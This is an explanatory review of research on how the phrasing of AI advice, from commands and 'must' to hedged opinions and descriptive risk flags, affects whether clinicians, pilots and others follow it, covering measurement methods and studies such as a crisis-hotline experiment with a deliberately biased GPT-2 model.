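# How the phrasing of AI recommendations affects whether people follow them

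## What changes when only the wording changes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as prescribing software, chatbots and robots warn doctors about doses, answer questions about mortgages and remind people to take tablets. A system can present the same facts and favour the same action in the form of a command, a suggestion, a cautious opinion, a bare finding or a rule. The question is whether this choice of wording changes what people do, and by how much. Linguists, psychologists and medical researchers studied such choices long before chatbots existed, mostly in human advisers and written guidelines, and research on AI advice has borrowed many of their methods.

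A patient takes 1,000 mg a day of a drug that the kidneys clear from the blood. A test shows that the kidneys are filtering about 38 ml a minute, less than half the rate of a healthy young adult. Software that recommends halving the dose could report the test result and then word its recommendation in at least eight ways.

| Version | Wording after the test result | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|
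| Command | "Halve the dose." | Imperative mood |
| Obligation | "You must halve the dose." | Strong deontic modal |
| Advice | "You should halve the dose." | Weaker deontic modal |
| Option | "You may consider halving the dose." | Deontic modal of permission |
| Hedged opinion | "I'm not sure, but halving the dose is probably right." | Hedges |
| Risk flag | "At this level of kidney function the drug can build up and cause harm." | A risk, with no action named |
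| Expert's ruling | "The hospital's kidney specialists say to halve the dose." | Appeal to expertise |
| Policy requirement | "Hospital policy requires half the dose at this level of kidney function." | Appeal to a rule |

Seven of the eight are prescriptive recommendations, which name the action to take. The eighth, the risk flag, is a descriptive flag, which reports a finding or a risk and lets the reader decide what to do. All eight can serve as directives, because a directive is anything said or written to get someone to do something, whatever its grammar.

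### Mood, modality, hedges and authority

The encyclopedia article *Modality and Language* defines grammatical mood as a marking on the main verb that expresses some kind of modal meaning, and adds that English has very little of it. The English imperative is just the bare verb, usually without a subject, as in "Halve the dose". This form alone doesn't determine whether a sentence is an order. In *Priority modality*, Kaufmann (2026) gives the example of someone who asks the way to Harlem and hears "Take the A-train". Nobody takes this for an order. The speaker is naming a means to the asker's own goal, and "You should take the A-train" serves nearly the same purpose.

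Modality is the expression of possibility and necessity. Epistemic modality concerns what may or must be true given the evidence, as when someone who sees wet umbrellas says "It has to be raining." Deontic modality concerns what people may or must do given a law, a rule or a moral principle, as in "Visitors have to leave by six." English uses many of the same words for both. For example, "may" expresses possibility in "The drug may be building up" and permission in "You may halve the dose." Many linguists class advice about the means to a goal as teleological and keep "deontic" for rules and morals. Kaufmann notes that others use "deontic" for this whole family of meanings. The broad use suits medical advice, where the rule and the goal usually call for the same action.

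Deontic modals differ in strength. It makes sense to say that Mary ought to get her cat vaccinated but doesn't have to, and it makes no sense to say the reverse. "Must" also resembles a command in one respect that "should" does not. A speaker can say "Sam should go to confession, but he's not going to"; with "must" the sentence jars, just as a command would if the speaker added that the hearer was not going to obey. (How much obligation readers actually hear in each word is a matter for surveys.)

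The effect of "must" also depends on the speaker's authority. A parent who tells a child "You must stay indoors" creates an obligation, and linguists call this use of "must" performative. A bystander can at most describe an obligation that already exists, and some linguists doubt that "must" in a main clause allows even that. Prescribing software has no authority to create duties, so a reader who sees "must" is left to guess whether a danger to the patient, a specialist or the hospital's lawyers are behind it. "Hospital policy requires" leaves less to guess because it describes an existing rule and names the source.

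A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Hedges overlap with epistemic modals, so "The butler is, I suspect, guilty" commits the speaker to little more than "The butler might be guilty." A hedge can cast doubt on a fact, as in "The test result is probably accurate," or on an action even when the fact is certain, as in "Halving the dose is probably right." An authority appeal is a reason to comply that rests on the standing of a person, institution, rule or body of expertise. It can be combined with the other features, as in "Policy says you may consider halving the dose."

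### What researchers measure

Studies of wording use at least six different outcomes, and a wording can move one of them without moving the rest.

Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. The paper contrasts trust with reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. Felt pressure is how strongly readers feel pushed. If it seems to threaten their freedom to choose, it can arouse psychological reactance, a mixture of anger and counter-argument. Intention is what people say they would do. The survey *Evidence-informed language*, for instance, asked medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries how different recommendation wordings affected their intentions to treat. Their answers are informative, but they did not affect any patient's treatment.

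Adherence is how often, or with what odds, people choose the advised action. In the example, it is the share of doctors who halve the dose. With software alerts, researchers often count overrides instead, where the doctor dismisses the alert without doing what it advises. Deference means putting the adviser's judgement in place of one's own. A doctor who looks up the kidney result, agrees with the advice and halves the dose has adhered without deferring, but counting halved doses does not separate that doctor from a colleague who clicked "accept" without reading the advice. Decision accuracy is whether the choice was right.

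Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that directly measured how people behaved when given AI advice. Twenty also collected ratings such as confidence or trust, but the reviewers concluded that these ratings do not show whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. A person can trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it but have to rely on it anyway. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited novices, so they offer limited evidence about professionals at work.

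Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. If the laboratory mixed up two samples and the patient's kidneys are healthy, a doctor who follows the advice to halve the dose has overrelied. If the result is correct, a doctor who leaves the dose alone has underrelied.

Researchers count these errors in different ways. The traditional count treats anyone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice as overrelying, even if they would have made the same mistake alone. A stricter count includes only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice, so overreliance means giving up a correct answer for a wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the first answer already matches the advice, the final answer is not evidence of reliance. The stricter count requires researchers to record a first answer before showing the advice,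 and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did this.

When people follow AI advice more often, they can end up following more bad advice too. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants could see the system's separate assessments from the photographs and from the car's specifications. The experimenters had arranged the cases so that agreement between the two was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Seeing the assessments agree still made people follow the advice more, and they became no better at telling good advice from bad. The study tested a display rather than wording, but forceful wording could plausibly have the same effect. If a wording raised adherence to this system by ten percentage points on good and bad advice alike, people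 would follow 7.5 more pieces of good advice and 2.5 more of bad in every 100 decisions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to follow bad advice compared with rejecting good advice.

### Odds ratios and the weight of advice

For yes-or-no choices, studies often report an odds ratio, which is the odds under one wording divided by the odds under another. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p / (1 − p). Suppose 50 of 100 doctors follow a recommendation that says they "should" halve a dose, and 60 of 100 follow one that says they "must". The odds are 50/50 = 1 and 60/40 = 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5, and adherence is ten percentage points higher with "must".

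To convert an odds ratio back into a probability one needs the starting rate. Multiply the starting odds by the odds ratio, then divide the result by one plus itself. The same ratio produces quite different changes depending on where people began:

| Adherence before | Odds before | Odds after (ratio of 2) | Adherence after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 18% | +8 points |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 67% | +17 points |
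| 90% | 9 | 18 | 95% | +5 points |

An odds ratio of 2 thus does not mean that twice as many people complied. The odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the two percentages. In an experiment in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 77% of one group of readers gave a certain answer under one wording and 35% under the other. The odds ratio was 6.31, although 77% is only 2.2 times 35%.

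For numerical judgements the usual measure is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from zero if they ignore it to one if they adopt it completely. If a doctor first settles on 800 mg, the software advises 500 mg, and the doctor prescribes 680 mg, the weight is (680 − 800) / (500 − 800) = 0.4, or 40% of the way. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found a mean of 0.39. Averaging two equally good estimates would give 0.5, so by that standard people tend to rely on advice too little. They also found signs of publication bias, which suggests that the true figure is somewhat lower.

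The measure has weaknesses that matter for research on wording. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. Bailey and colleagues point out that researchers usually score movement away from the advice as zero, so if a command irritated some readers into doing the opposite, they would appear to have ignored it. An average of 0.4 also doesn't show whether everybody moved 40% of the way or 40% of people adopted the advice and 60% disregarded it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits Soll and Larrick with this warning about averages.

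The method of averaging can also change the result. In the forecasting experiment of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the pooled estimate of the weight participants gave to advice was 0.65 for a company's AI and 0.55 for a human expert. Averaging each participant's weight of advice, after dropping small gaps and truncating extreme values, reversed the order, with 0.38 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert. The pooled estimates had wide, overlapping margins of error, so neither ranking deserves much confidence.

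When people choose between options instead of naming a number, the equivalent measure is the switch fraction. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines it as how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice.

### Why the content is hard to hold constant

Changing "may" to "must" also changes the meaning of a recommendation. "You may halve the dose" is true if the rules permit it, whereas "You must halve the dose" is true only if they permit nothing else. A reader who treats the two sentences differently has therefore understood them correctly.

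Medical guidelines deliberately use different verbs to show how strong their advice is. The milk-allergy guideline *World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action* follows GRADE, a system for grading medical evidence and recommendations. When its panel "recommends" a treatment, the advice is strong, and most fully informed patients would want to follow it. When the panel "suggests" a treatment, a majority would want it but many would not. A doctor who reads "suggests" and discusses the options with the patient is following the guideline as intended, though a study that only counted treatments might record lower adherence.

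The problem persists even when two wordings are true in exactly the same circumstances. Beef that is 75% lean is 25% fat, yet people prefer the "lean" description. Psychologists long treated such framing effects as errors of reasoning. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) proposed a stricter test of equivalence, under which two descriptions are "information equivalent" only if listeners can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. *Framing effects and rationality*, also by Sher and McKenzie, develops the argument. If speakers are more likely to choose wording A when some condition holds than when it does not, then hearing A makes that condition more probable than hearing B would, so listeners have reason to take the wording into account.

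A doctor who obeys alerts that say "must" and skims past those that say "may consider" may be responding to information about risk rather than yielding to pressure. Suppose 30% of a hospital's alerts concern serious dangers, and the people who write them use "must" for 80% of the serious alerts and 10% of the minor ones, and "may consider" for the rest. Among 1,000 alerts, "must" would appear on 240 serious and 70 minor ones, so an alert with that wording would have about a 77% chance of concerning a serious danger. "May consider" would appear on 60 serious and 630 minor ones, a chance of about 9%.

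There is some direct evidence that people reason this way. Holmes and colleagues studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", whose structure implies that boys set the standard. Across two experiments with 1,593 participants, people who were generally better at detecting such implications were also more likely to judge the group presented as the standard to be more able. The finding is correlational, but it held after the researchers controlled for several other social and reasoning abilities. Readers did not always accept the implication. When the wording invoked a stereotype, the effect was smaller among participants who said the key sentences had influenced their judgement.

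The inferences readers draw from wording may be wrong. *Flying blind?*, a review of guideline advice on monitoring ten chronic diseases, identified no direct evidence for 39 of 89 "should" recommendations from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England. Wording can also signal consequences for the doctor as well as the patient. The *Concise Guidelines of the European Cardiac Arrhythmias Society (ECAS)* complain that doctors now feel bound by recommendations however weak the data, and that legal disputes tend to depend on them. A doctor who follows a recommendation worded "policy requires" may be thinking sensibly about liability.

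The same problem arises in survey experiments, where changing one attribute in a description can also change what readers believe about others. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) observed in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that calling an imaginary country "a democracy" also changes readers' beliefs about where it is.

Features of wording also tend to occur together in real texts, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. Dutch general practitioners followed vague guideline recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time (an odds ratio of about 3.8), according to research by Grol and colleagues cited in *Developing clinical practice guidelines*. But a guideline panel may write vaguely because the evidence is poor or the right action varies between patients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clarity. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*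 (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) defines the isolated effect of a feature as the average difference in outcome between texts with and without it, over the same mix of everything else in the text. Estimates of this effect are inaccurate when the analysis omits other parts of the language that also influence readers. For some features, the isolated effect may not be worth estimating. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism alone is hard to interpret.

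A well-controlled experiment on wording must vary only one feature of the phrasing. Every version must give the same facts, imply the same action and rest on equally strong evidence. As far as possible, readers must also believe that the evidence is equally strong. The researchers must record what people do as well as what they feel or intend.

Few pairs from the table of eight would isolate the effect of wording without extra controls. "Halve the dose" against "You should halve the dose" comes close. The risk flag doesn't imply the same action, since a doctor could respond to it by stopping the drug, changing to another or repeating the test. The policy version adds the fact that a policy exists. "Must" and "may consider" imply different strengths of evidence, so the experimenter would need to control for that, for example by printing the same sentence about the quality of the studies under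 both versions and asking participants afterwards how dangerous they thought the situation was. If the groups give the same answer and still act differently, the cause is probably the word's force rather than what readers inferred from it.

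## Naming an action versus reporting a finding

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a biased AI system would distort people's decisions about mental health emergencies, and whether the size of the distortion would differ between prescriptive recommendations and descriptive flags.

### The crisis hotline experiment

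The researchers recruited 438 clinicians by emailing staff at hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man in a given call was Caucasian or African-American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

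One group decided without any AI. The others received advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that the researchers had trained further. The biased version suggested calling the police much more often when the man was African-American or Muslim, and 2,000 short example sentences were enough to create this bias. The unbiased version was equally likely to suggest calling the police whatever the man's race or religion. Nadis (2022), in *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, reports that participants did not know which version they had, or that the advice could be biased.

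Some participants saw a prescriptive recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", while others saw a descriptive flag, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". Each participant saw only one style and one version of the model. Each combination of style and version had 79 to 114 people, counting clinicians and non-experts separately.

The first table gives the odds ratios for calling the police on men of different races and religions. A value of 1 means equal treatment. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

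| Comparison | No AI | Biased model, recommendation | Biased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American v. Caucasian | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, Muslim v. religion not mentioned | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Non-experts, African-American v. Caucasian | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
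| Non-experts, Muslim v. religion not mentioned | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a statistically significant disparity in how often they chose to call the police. With biased recommendations, both groups were more likely to call the police on African-American and Muslim men. With biased flags, the disparities were again not statistically significant. Clinicians were not obviously less affected by the biased recommendations than non-experts.

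The results without AI do not prove that the participants were free of prejudice. The summaries stated race and religion outright, in one case by saying that a man had not been drinking because he was a practising Muslim. Adam and colleagues accept that a name, an accent or a photograph might have produced more bias.

They also measured adherence directly, by comparing the odds of calling the police when the model favoured the police with the odds when it favoured medical help. Among clinicians who used the biased model, the odds ratio was 2.82 with recommendations and 0.87 with flags. Suppose 30% of clinicians would call the police when the model favoured medical help. These ratios imply that when it favoured the police, 55% would call them with recommendations and 27% with flags.

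### Comparing the two styles directly

Adam and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each group. They found significant adherence in some groups and not in others, but this alone doesn't establish that the groups differ. One estimate can fall just inside the significance threshold and another just outside it. Readers can compare the groups directly using the published intervals.

The calculation uses natural logarithms, because the uncertainty around an odds ratio is roughly symmetrical on that scale. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. For clinicians with the biased model:

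- Difference between the styles: ln 2.82 − ln 0.87 = 1.037 + 0.139 = 1.176
- Standard error with recommendations: (ln 4.40 − ln 1.81) / 3.92 = 0.227
- Standard error with flags: (ln 1.33 − ln 0.57) / 3.92 = 0.216
- Standard error of the difference: √(0.227² + 0.216²) = 0.313
- z = 1.176 / 0.313 = 3.8

The squared errors can be added because the two groups contained different people. By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as significant. The same steps give the other rows of the next table. Its fourth column shows how many times larger the odds ratio was with recommendations.

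| Participants and model | Recommendation | Flag | Ratio of the two | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 3.2 (1.8–6.0) | 3.8 |
| Clinicians, unbiased | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 1.7 (0.95–3.2) | 1.8 |
| Non-experts, biased | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) | 3.9 (2.3–6.4) | 5.2 |
| Non-experts, unbiased | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 2.4 (1.4–4.2) | 3.2 |

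Recommendations clearly produced more adherence than flags in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, clinicians with the unbiased model, adherence was also higher for recommendations, but the data are compatible with no difference.

The evidence that flags reduced disparities is weaker. The difference between the two styles has a z of 1.2 among clinicians and 1.8 among non-experts for the disparity between African-American and Caucasian men, and 2.2 and 3.0 for the disparity affecting Muslim men. Among clinicians who saw biased flags, the interval for the racial disparity (0.76 to 1.65) includes 1.54, which Adam and colleagues estimated for clinicians who saw biased recommendations. Their conclusion that flags allowed people to keep their "original, unbiased decision-making" therefore has better support for religion than for race.

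Disparities are harder to detect than adherence in this kind of experiment. The bias changed only some of the model's suggestions, and participants followed only some of those. A real reduction in the racial disparity could easily have gone undetected in a sample of this size. A single statistical model of all the groups would test for such a reduction better than a calculation from rounded intervals, and the researchers have published the data needed for that analysis.

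### What a missing flag means

The comparison is fair only if the two styles carried the same information, and they nearly did when the model favoured the police. Participants already had a rule that linked violence to the police, so a flag for violence pointed to the same choice as "you should call for police help". The meanings still differ somewhat, because a risk can be small, whereas "you should call" implies that the risk is large enough to act on.

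The styles differed much more when the model favoured medical help, because the recommendation groups read advice to send it while the flag groups saw no flag. A missing flag is easy to overlook, and participants may not treat it as evidence that a man is safe. Because the adherence odds ratio compares the two kinds of call, it could be larger for recommendations even if "should" and "flagged" were equally persuasive.

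We can roughly estimate how much this could matter by assuming that an explicit message moves people equally far in either direction on the logarithmic scale, and that a blank doesn't move them. Removing the message from the medical cases would then halve the logarithm of the odds ratio, which means taking the square root of the odds ratio. For clinicians with the unbiased model, 2.74 would fall to 1.66, close to the 1.57 that Adam and colleagues observed. For non-experts with the unbiased model, 2.87 would fall to 1.69, just inside the interval around the observed 1.18.

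For the biased model, however, the predicted values are 1.68 for clinicians and 1.95 for non-experts, above the observed intervals, which end at 1.33 and 1.43. On these assumptions, the missing messages could explain the whole difference between styles for the unbiased model, but only part of it for the biased one. An experiment could test this by replacing the blank with an explicit statement of low risk, such as "our model has found a low risk of violence".

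It is also unclear why clinicians would heed flags from one model and ignore them from the other. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model favoured the police so often that clinicians found its flags unreasonable, but clinicians followed the biased model's recommendations about as strongly as the unbiased model's. The difference between the two flag groups, 1.57 against 0.87, is also borderline, with a z of about 1.95, so there may be little difference to explain.

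### What weaker influence costs

Flags also reduced the influence of the unbiased model. Among non-experts, its flags had no detectable effect on decisions, but its recommendations nearly tripled the odds of calling the police. People who disregard advice that is usually right lose the benefit of it. The hotline experiment can't show how large that loss is, because an unbiased model can still be wrong and the main analysis did not score decisions as right or wrong.

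*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other senior clinicians to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery in 12 simulated cases based on real patients. Participants listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had 30 seconds more to finish their answers. The researchers scored the answers against expert review of the need for blood and records of the surgery performed.

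In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a display collected the child's vital signs and injuries during the report and highlighted abnormal findings. In a third set, the same display also gave risk predictions and explicit recommendations after the report ended. The researchers simulated the system and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | p |
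|---|---|---|
| Information v. no AI | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendations v. no AI | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendations v. information alone | 1.44 (0.96–2.14) | 0.15 |

Clinicians did better with recommendations than with no support, but it is unclear whether they did better with recommendations than with information. The last row compares the two directly. Its estimate favours recommendations, with an interval that runs from a slight disadvantage to a doubling of the odds.

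The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. In about a third of the decisions assigned to the recommendation display (134 of 408), participants answered and moved on before any recommendation appeared. Participants changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a recommendation only 16 times, and in one of those cases the recommendation was wrong. Final answers chosen during the spoken report were correct 64% of the time with the recommendation display and 55% of the time with information alone, although the two displays were identical until the report ended. These figures exclude answers that participants later changed, which explains some of the gap. Even so, something other than the recommendations probably contributed to the better results.

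There was little sign that wrong recommendations did harm. Participants only twice abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after seeing a wrong recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that clinicians often used the recommendations to check a decision they had already made. Advice given at the outset might have a different effect.

The experiment therefore supports adding a recommendation to good information, at least when the recommendation comes late. It doesn't isolate the effect of naming an action, because the fuller display also included risk predictions. Eighteen clinicians considered the recommendations and twelve ignored them. During the system's design, one physician complained that a label of medium risk didn't answer the main question: "is it recommended, or is it not?"

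### When the advice is wrong

Aviation researchers have long compared status displays, which report a condition, with command displays, which give the response to it. In one experiment on ice forming on aircraft, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. When the information was accurate, both displays helped pilots deal with the ice. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than those with none, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

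A pooled analysis of 18 automation experiments, published in 2014, also found that more automation generally improved performance when the automation worked and worsened it when the automation failed. The decline seemed most likely once a system moved beyond analysing information to selecting actions. These experiments varied the amount of help as well as its form, so they are only indirect evidence about wording.

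Newer studies show how a suggested action can keep pilots from noticing a better one. In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (2022), Friesen, Borst and colleagues asked eight helicopter pilots to fly around bad weather in a simulator. One display drew a single suggested route, another showed which routes were possible and how much distance they would add, and a basic display showed only the helicopter, its targets and the weather.

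The researchers then created situations that the software could not handle. In one, a shorter route ran through a gap in the weather, but it needed two turns and the software could calculate only routes with one. In the other, new bad weather blocked the suggested route. Pilots who saw the suggested route made the best choice in 6 of these 16 decisions, compared with 14 for pilots with either of the other displays.

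The pilots still preferred the suggested route, even when new weather had made it obviously wrong. The suggestion did help on the course without new weather, where pilots who had it never overestimated how far their remaining fuel would take them. Pilots made that mistake four times with the basic display and five times with the display of possible routes. In the difficult situations, pilots chose routes equally well with either of those two displays, so the suggestion probably did harm there, and the extra information about possible routes brought no measurable gain.

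*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) found a less clear pattern among 32 airline pilots, who had to choose an alternative airport in three simulated emergencies. Eight pilots received recommendations, eight received continuous hints about conditions at nearby airports, eight received both and eight had no AI. In one scenario, the system favoured Hanover but had no information about the heavy traffic that made landing there a poor choice. One pilot without AI chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with six who received recommendations, four who received hints and three who received both.

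Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant. Six of eight pilots versus four of eight is weak evidence that recommendations misled pilots more than hints did (one-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.30).

### From finding to action

Nadis reports that Hammaad Adam, the hotline study's lead author, explains the difference between recommendations and flags by arguing that an instruction to call the police leaves little room for doubt, while a flag lets participants interpret the situation for themselves.

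Before choosing an action, a participant who sees a flag for violence must decide whether it is credible, compare it with the details of the call, and apply the rule about when to call the police. A recommendation names the action at the start, so the participant can accept it without going through these steps. Someone who does check it may look for reasons to confirm it and never consider the alternative. Zhang and colleagues call this backward reasoning, as opposed to forward reasoning from the facts to a decision.

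Some evidence of the difference comes from pilots who were asked to think aloud. After a simulated engine failure, all eight pilots with recommendations considered the airports at the top of the system's list, while six of the eight with hints came up with their own options. In the Hanover scenario, only two of the pilots with recommendations thought about traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to reason independently.

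A simpler explanation for the hotline results is that participants may have ignored the flags. Among non-experts, the adherence odds ratio for flags was 0.99 with the biased model and 1.18 with the unbiased one, and neither differed significantly from 1. People who ignore a biased flag make the same decisions as people who consider it carefully and reject it. The main evidence that anyone used the flags comes from clinicians with the unbiased model, where the interval for the odds ratio begins at 1.04, just above 1. Adam and colleagues did not record how participants reasoned, so we can't tell from their results whether participants considered the flags carefully or ignored them.

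In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present among 16 words. The AI support used outputs that the language model GPT-4 had generated in advance, and it was right 70% of the time. Some participants received a recommendation alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. Others could explore the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation, and a control group had no AI.

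The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell true cases from false ones from their willingness to answer yes. If H is the share of real themes a person accepts and F is the share of false themes, then

- sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower criterion means that the person needs less evidence to answer yes.

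Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but recommendations lowered the criterion. It was 0.19 lower than in the control group with a recommendation alone, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. For example, if a person accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones, lowering their criterion by 0.19 without changing their sensitivity would raise those rates to about 75% and 38%. In a criminal investigation, investigators who shifted in a similar way would identify more offenders and accuse more innocent people.

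Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a criterion 0.09 below the control group's, which was not a significant difference. As in the hotline experiment, the problem is that the reported comparisons are with the control group. The gap between exploration and a plain recommendation is 0.10, or about 1.7 standard errors if the groups were of similar size. The gap between exploration and a recommendation with an explanation is much clearer. Participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when exploring, compared with 28.9 when given a plain recommendation.

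Benk and Miller tested a more recent model than Adam and colleagues, but their study is not a replication. It compared ways of interacting with a system, and participants who got no recommendation had to explore the evidence instead of reading a one-line flag. The results suggest that recommendations can change which mistakes people make even when the total number stays about the same.

### Whose decision it is

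Another argument for descriptive output doesn't depend on whether it improves decisions. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) distinguishes accountability, which concerns who deserves blame or praise, from attributability, which concerns whose decision it really was. A decision is attributable to a person when it reflects their own value judgements. Someone can be accountable for a decision that isn't fully attributable to them, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee.

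Zeiser gives the example of a recruiter called Susan who wants a balanced and diverse team but sometimes puts specialist skills first. She uses software that ranks applicants and recommends the most promising. If she follows its ranking without knowing how it weighs experience against diversity, she makes the final choice, but that choice partly reflects priorities she never endorsed. This is true even if the software makes no factual errors. It is also not enough for the software's priorities to match hers by chance, because she must know what they are to adopt them.

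A recommendation to act presupposes an aim, an acceptable means and a way of weighing the drawbacks. A reported finding leaves more of these judgments to the user. If software reports that a mole may be cancerous, a doctor and patient can still choose to remove it, watch it or leave it alone, depending on what matters to the patient.

Zeiser also raises the main objection to this argument, that descriptions contain value judgements too. Developers decide what to measure, which data to use and what counts as fair. They must also decide when a risk is high enough to report. Suppose the designers of a hotline system consider it four times as bad to miss a violent case as to send the police needlessly. They should flag a call when the probability of violence is above 20%, because four times that probability then exceeds the probability of no violence. If they consider the two errors equally bad,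 the threshold is 50%. A user who sees only the flag can't tell which judgement the designers made.

In the airline experiment, the software highlighted slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, a sensible alternative to Hanover. Many pilots judged the runways safe but still found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover instead. The software's hint named no action, but the designers' choice of colour steered pilots towards one. Some trauma clinicians regarded synthesised information as fairly objective and had fewer concerns about it than about recommendations, so they may be less likely to notice when it misleads them.

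Zeiser therefore treats attributability as a matter of degree and suggests two other ways to protect it. Designers can make a system's values clear enough for users to endorse or reject, or they can let users adjust the system to match their own values. With either approach, the decision can still be the user's own when the system recommends an action. How much this matters depends on the decision. The hotline participants had little need to weigh values, because the researchers had already given them a rule for when to call the police. A doctor and patient discussing treatment near the end of life may disagree about what the treatment should achieve, so a recommendation would make much more of the decision for them.

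## How much obligation "must", "should" and "may" convey

A recommendation can be worded to urge an action strongly or gently. A doctor who reads "You must halve the dose" or "You may consider halving the dose" gets an impression of how binding the advice is, forms an intention, and then writes a prescription. Researchers have studied the first two steps mainly with clinical guidelines, whose writers use such words to show doctors how firm each piece of advice is. The researchers' surveys measure perceived obligation and intention, but not adherence.

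### How binding the words sound

The most direct measurement comes from an electronic survey of registrants for the 2008 annual conference of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. A third of them (445 of 1,332) answered. More than half of the respondents had experience developing guidelines, and 30% provided healthcare. They read recommendations, worded with 12 different deontic terms, about a clinical scenario. For each term, they moved a slider between 0 (no obligation) and 100 (full obligation) to show how much obligation they thought the guideline's authors intended.

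Readers agreed about "must", which had a median rating of 100 and an interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers) of only 5 points. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" had 33. The other terms fell in between, with wide, overlapping interquartile ranges, so readers disagreed about most of the words that guideline authors commonly use.

Readers rate "may" as conveying some obligation, although it literally gives only permission. Authors who mention a permitted treatment presumably think it worth using, and readers seem to infer this.

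In Weberschock, Dreher and colleagues' *Obligation of guideline recommendations*, 136 German-speaking guideline developers rated how much obligation 13 terms convey, on a scale from 0 to 100. They consistently gave "muss" (must) and "darf nicht" (must not) high ratings, but their ratings varied more for the words used in strong and weak recommendations, such as "soll" (shall) and "sollte" (should).

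The researchers compared these ratings with an earlier survey of guideline users. Developers rated "soll" 8.7 points higher than users had, so developers who choose it to mark a strong recommendation may expect users to feel more bound than they do. Developers rated "muss" and three negative phrases 2.9 to 9.4 points lower than users had. These differences are small on a 100-point scale.

Other evidence suggests that people agree fairly well about the order of strength of such words. *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, by Malle, reports four online studies in which people ranked or rated expressions of prescription and prohibition. In the last study, participants imagined learning the norms of a new community and rated, from 1 to 11, how strongly it wanted its members to do something described with each expression. The mean ratings were 5.4 for "suggested", 6.3 for "encouraged", 7.3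 for "called for", 8.9 for "expected" and 10.3 for "required", and their confidence intervals did not overlap.

Those intervals describe uncertainty about an average, which can be small even when individuals disagree a great deal. The spread between individuals can be estimated from the width of the interval and the number of raters, n:

standard deviation = (half the width of the interval / 1.96) × √n

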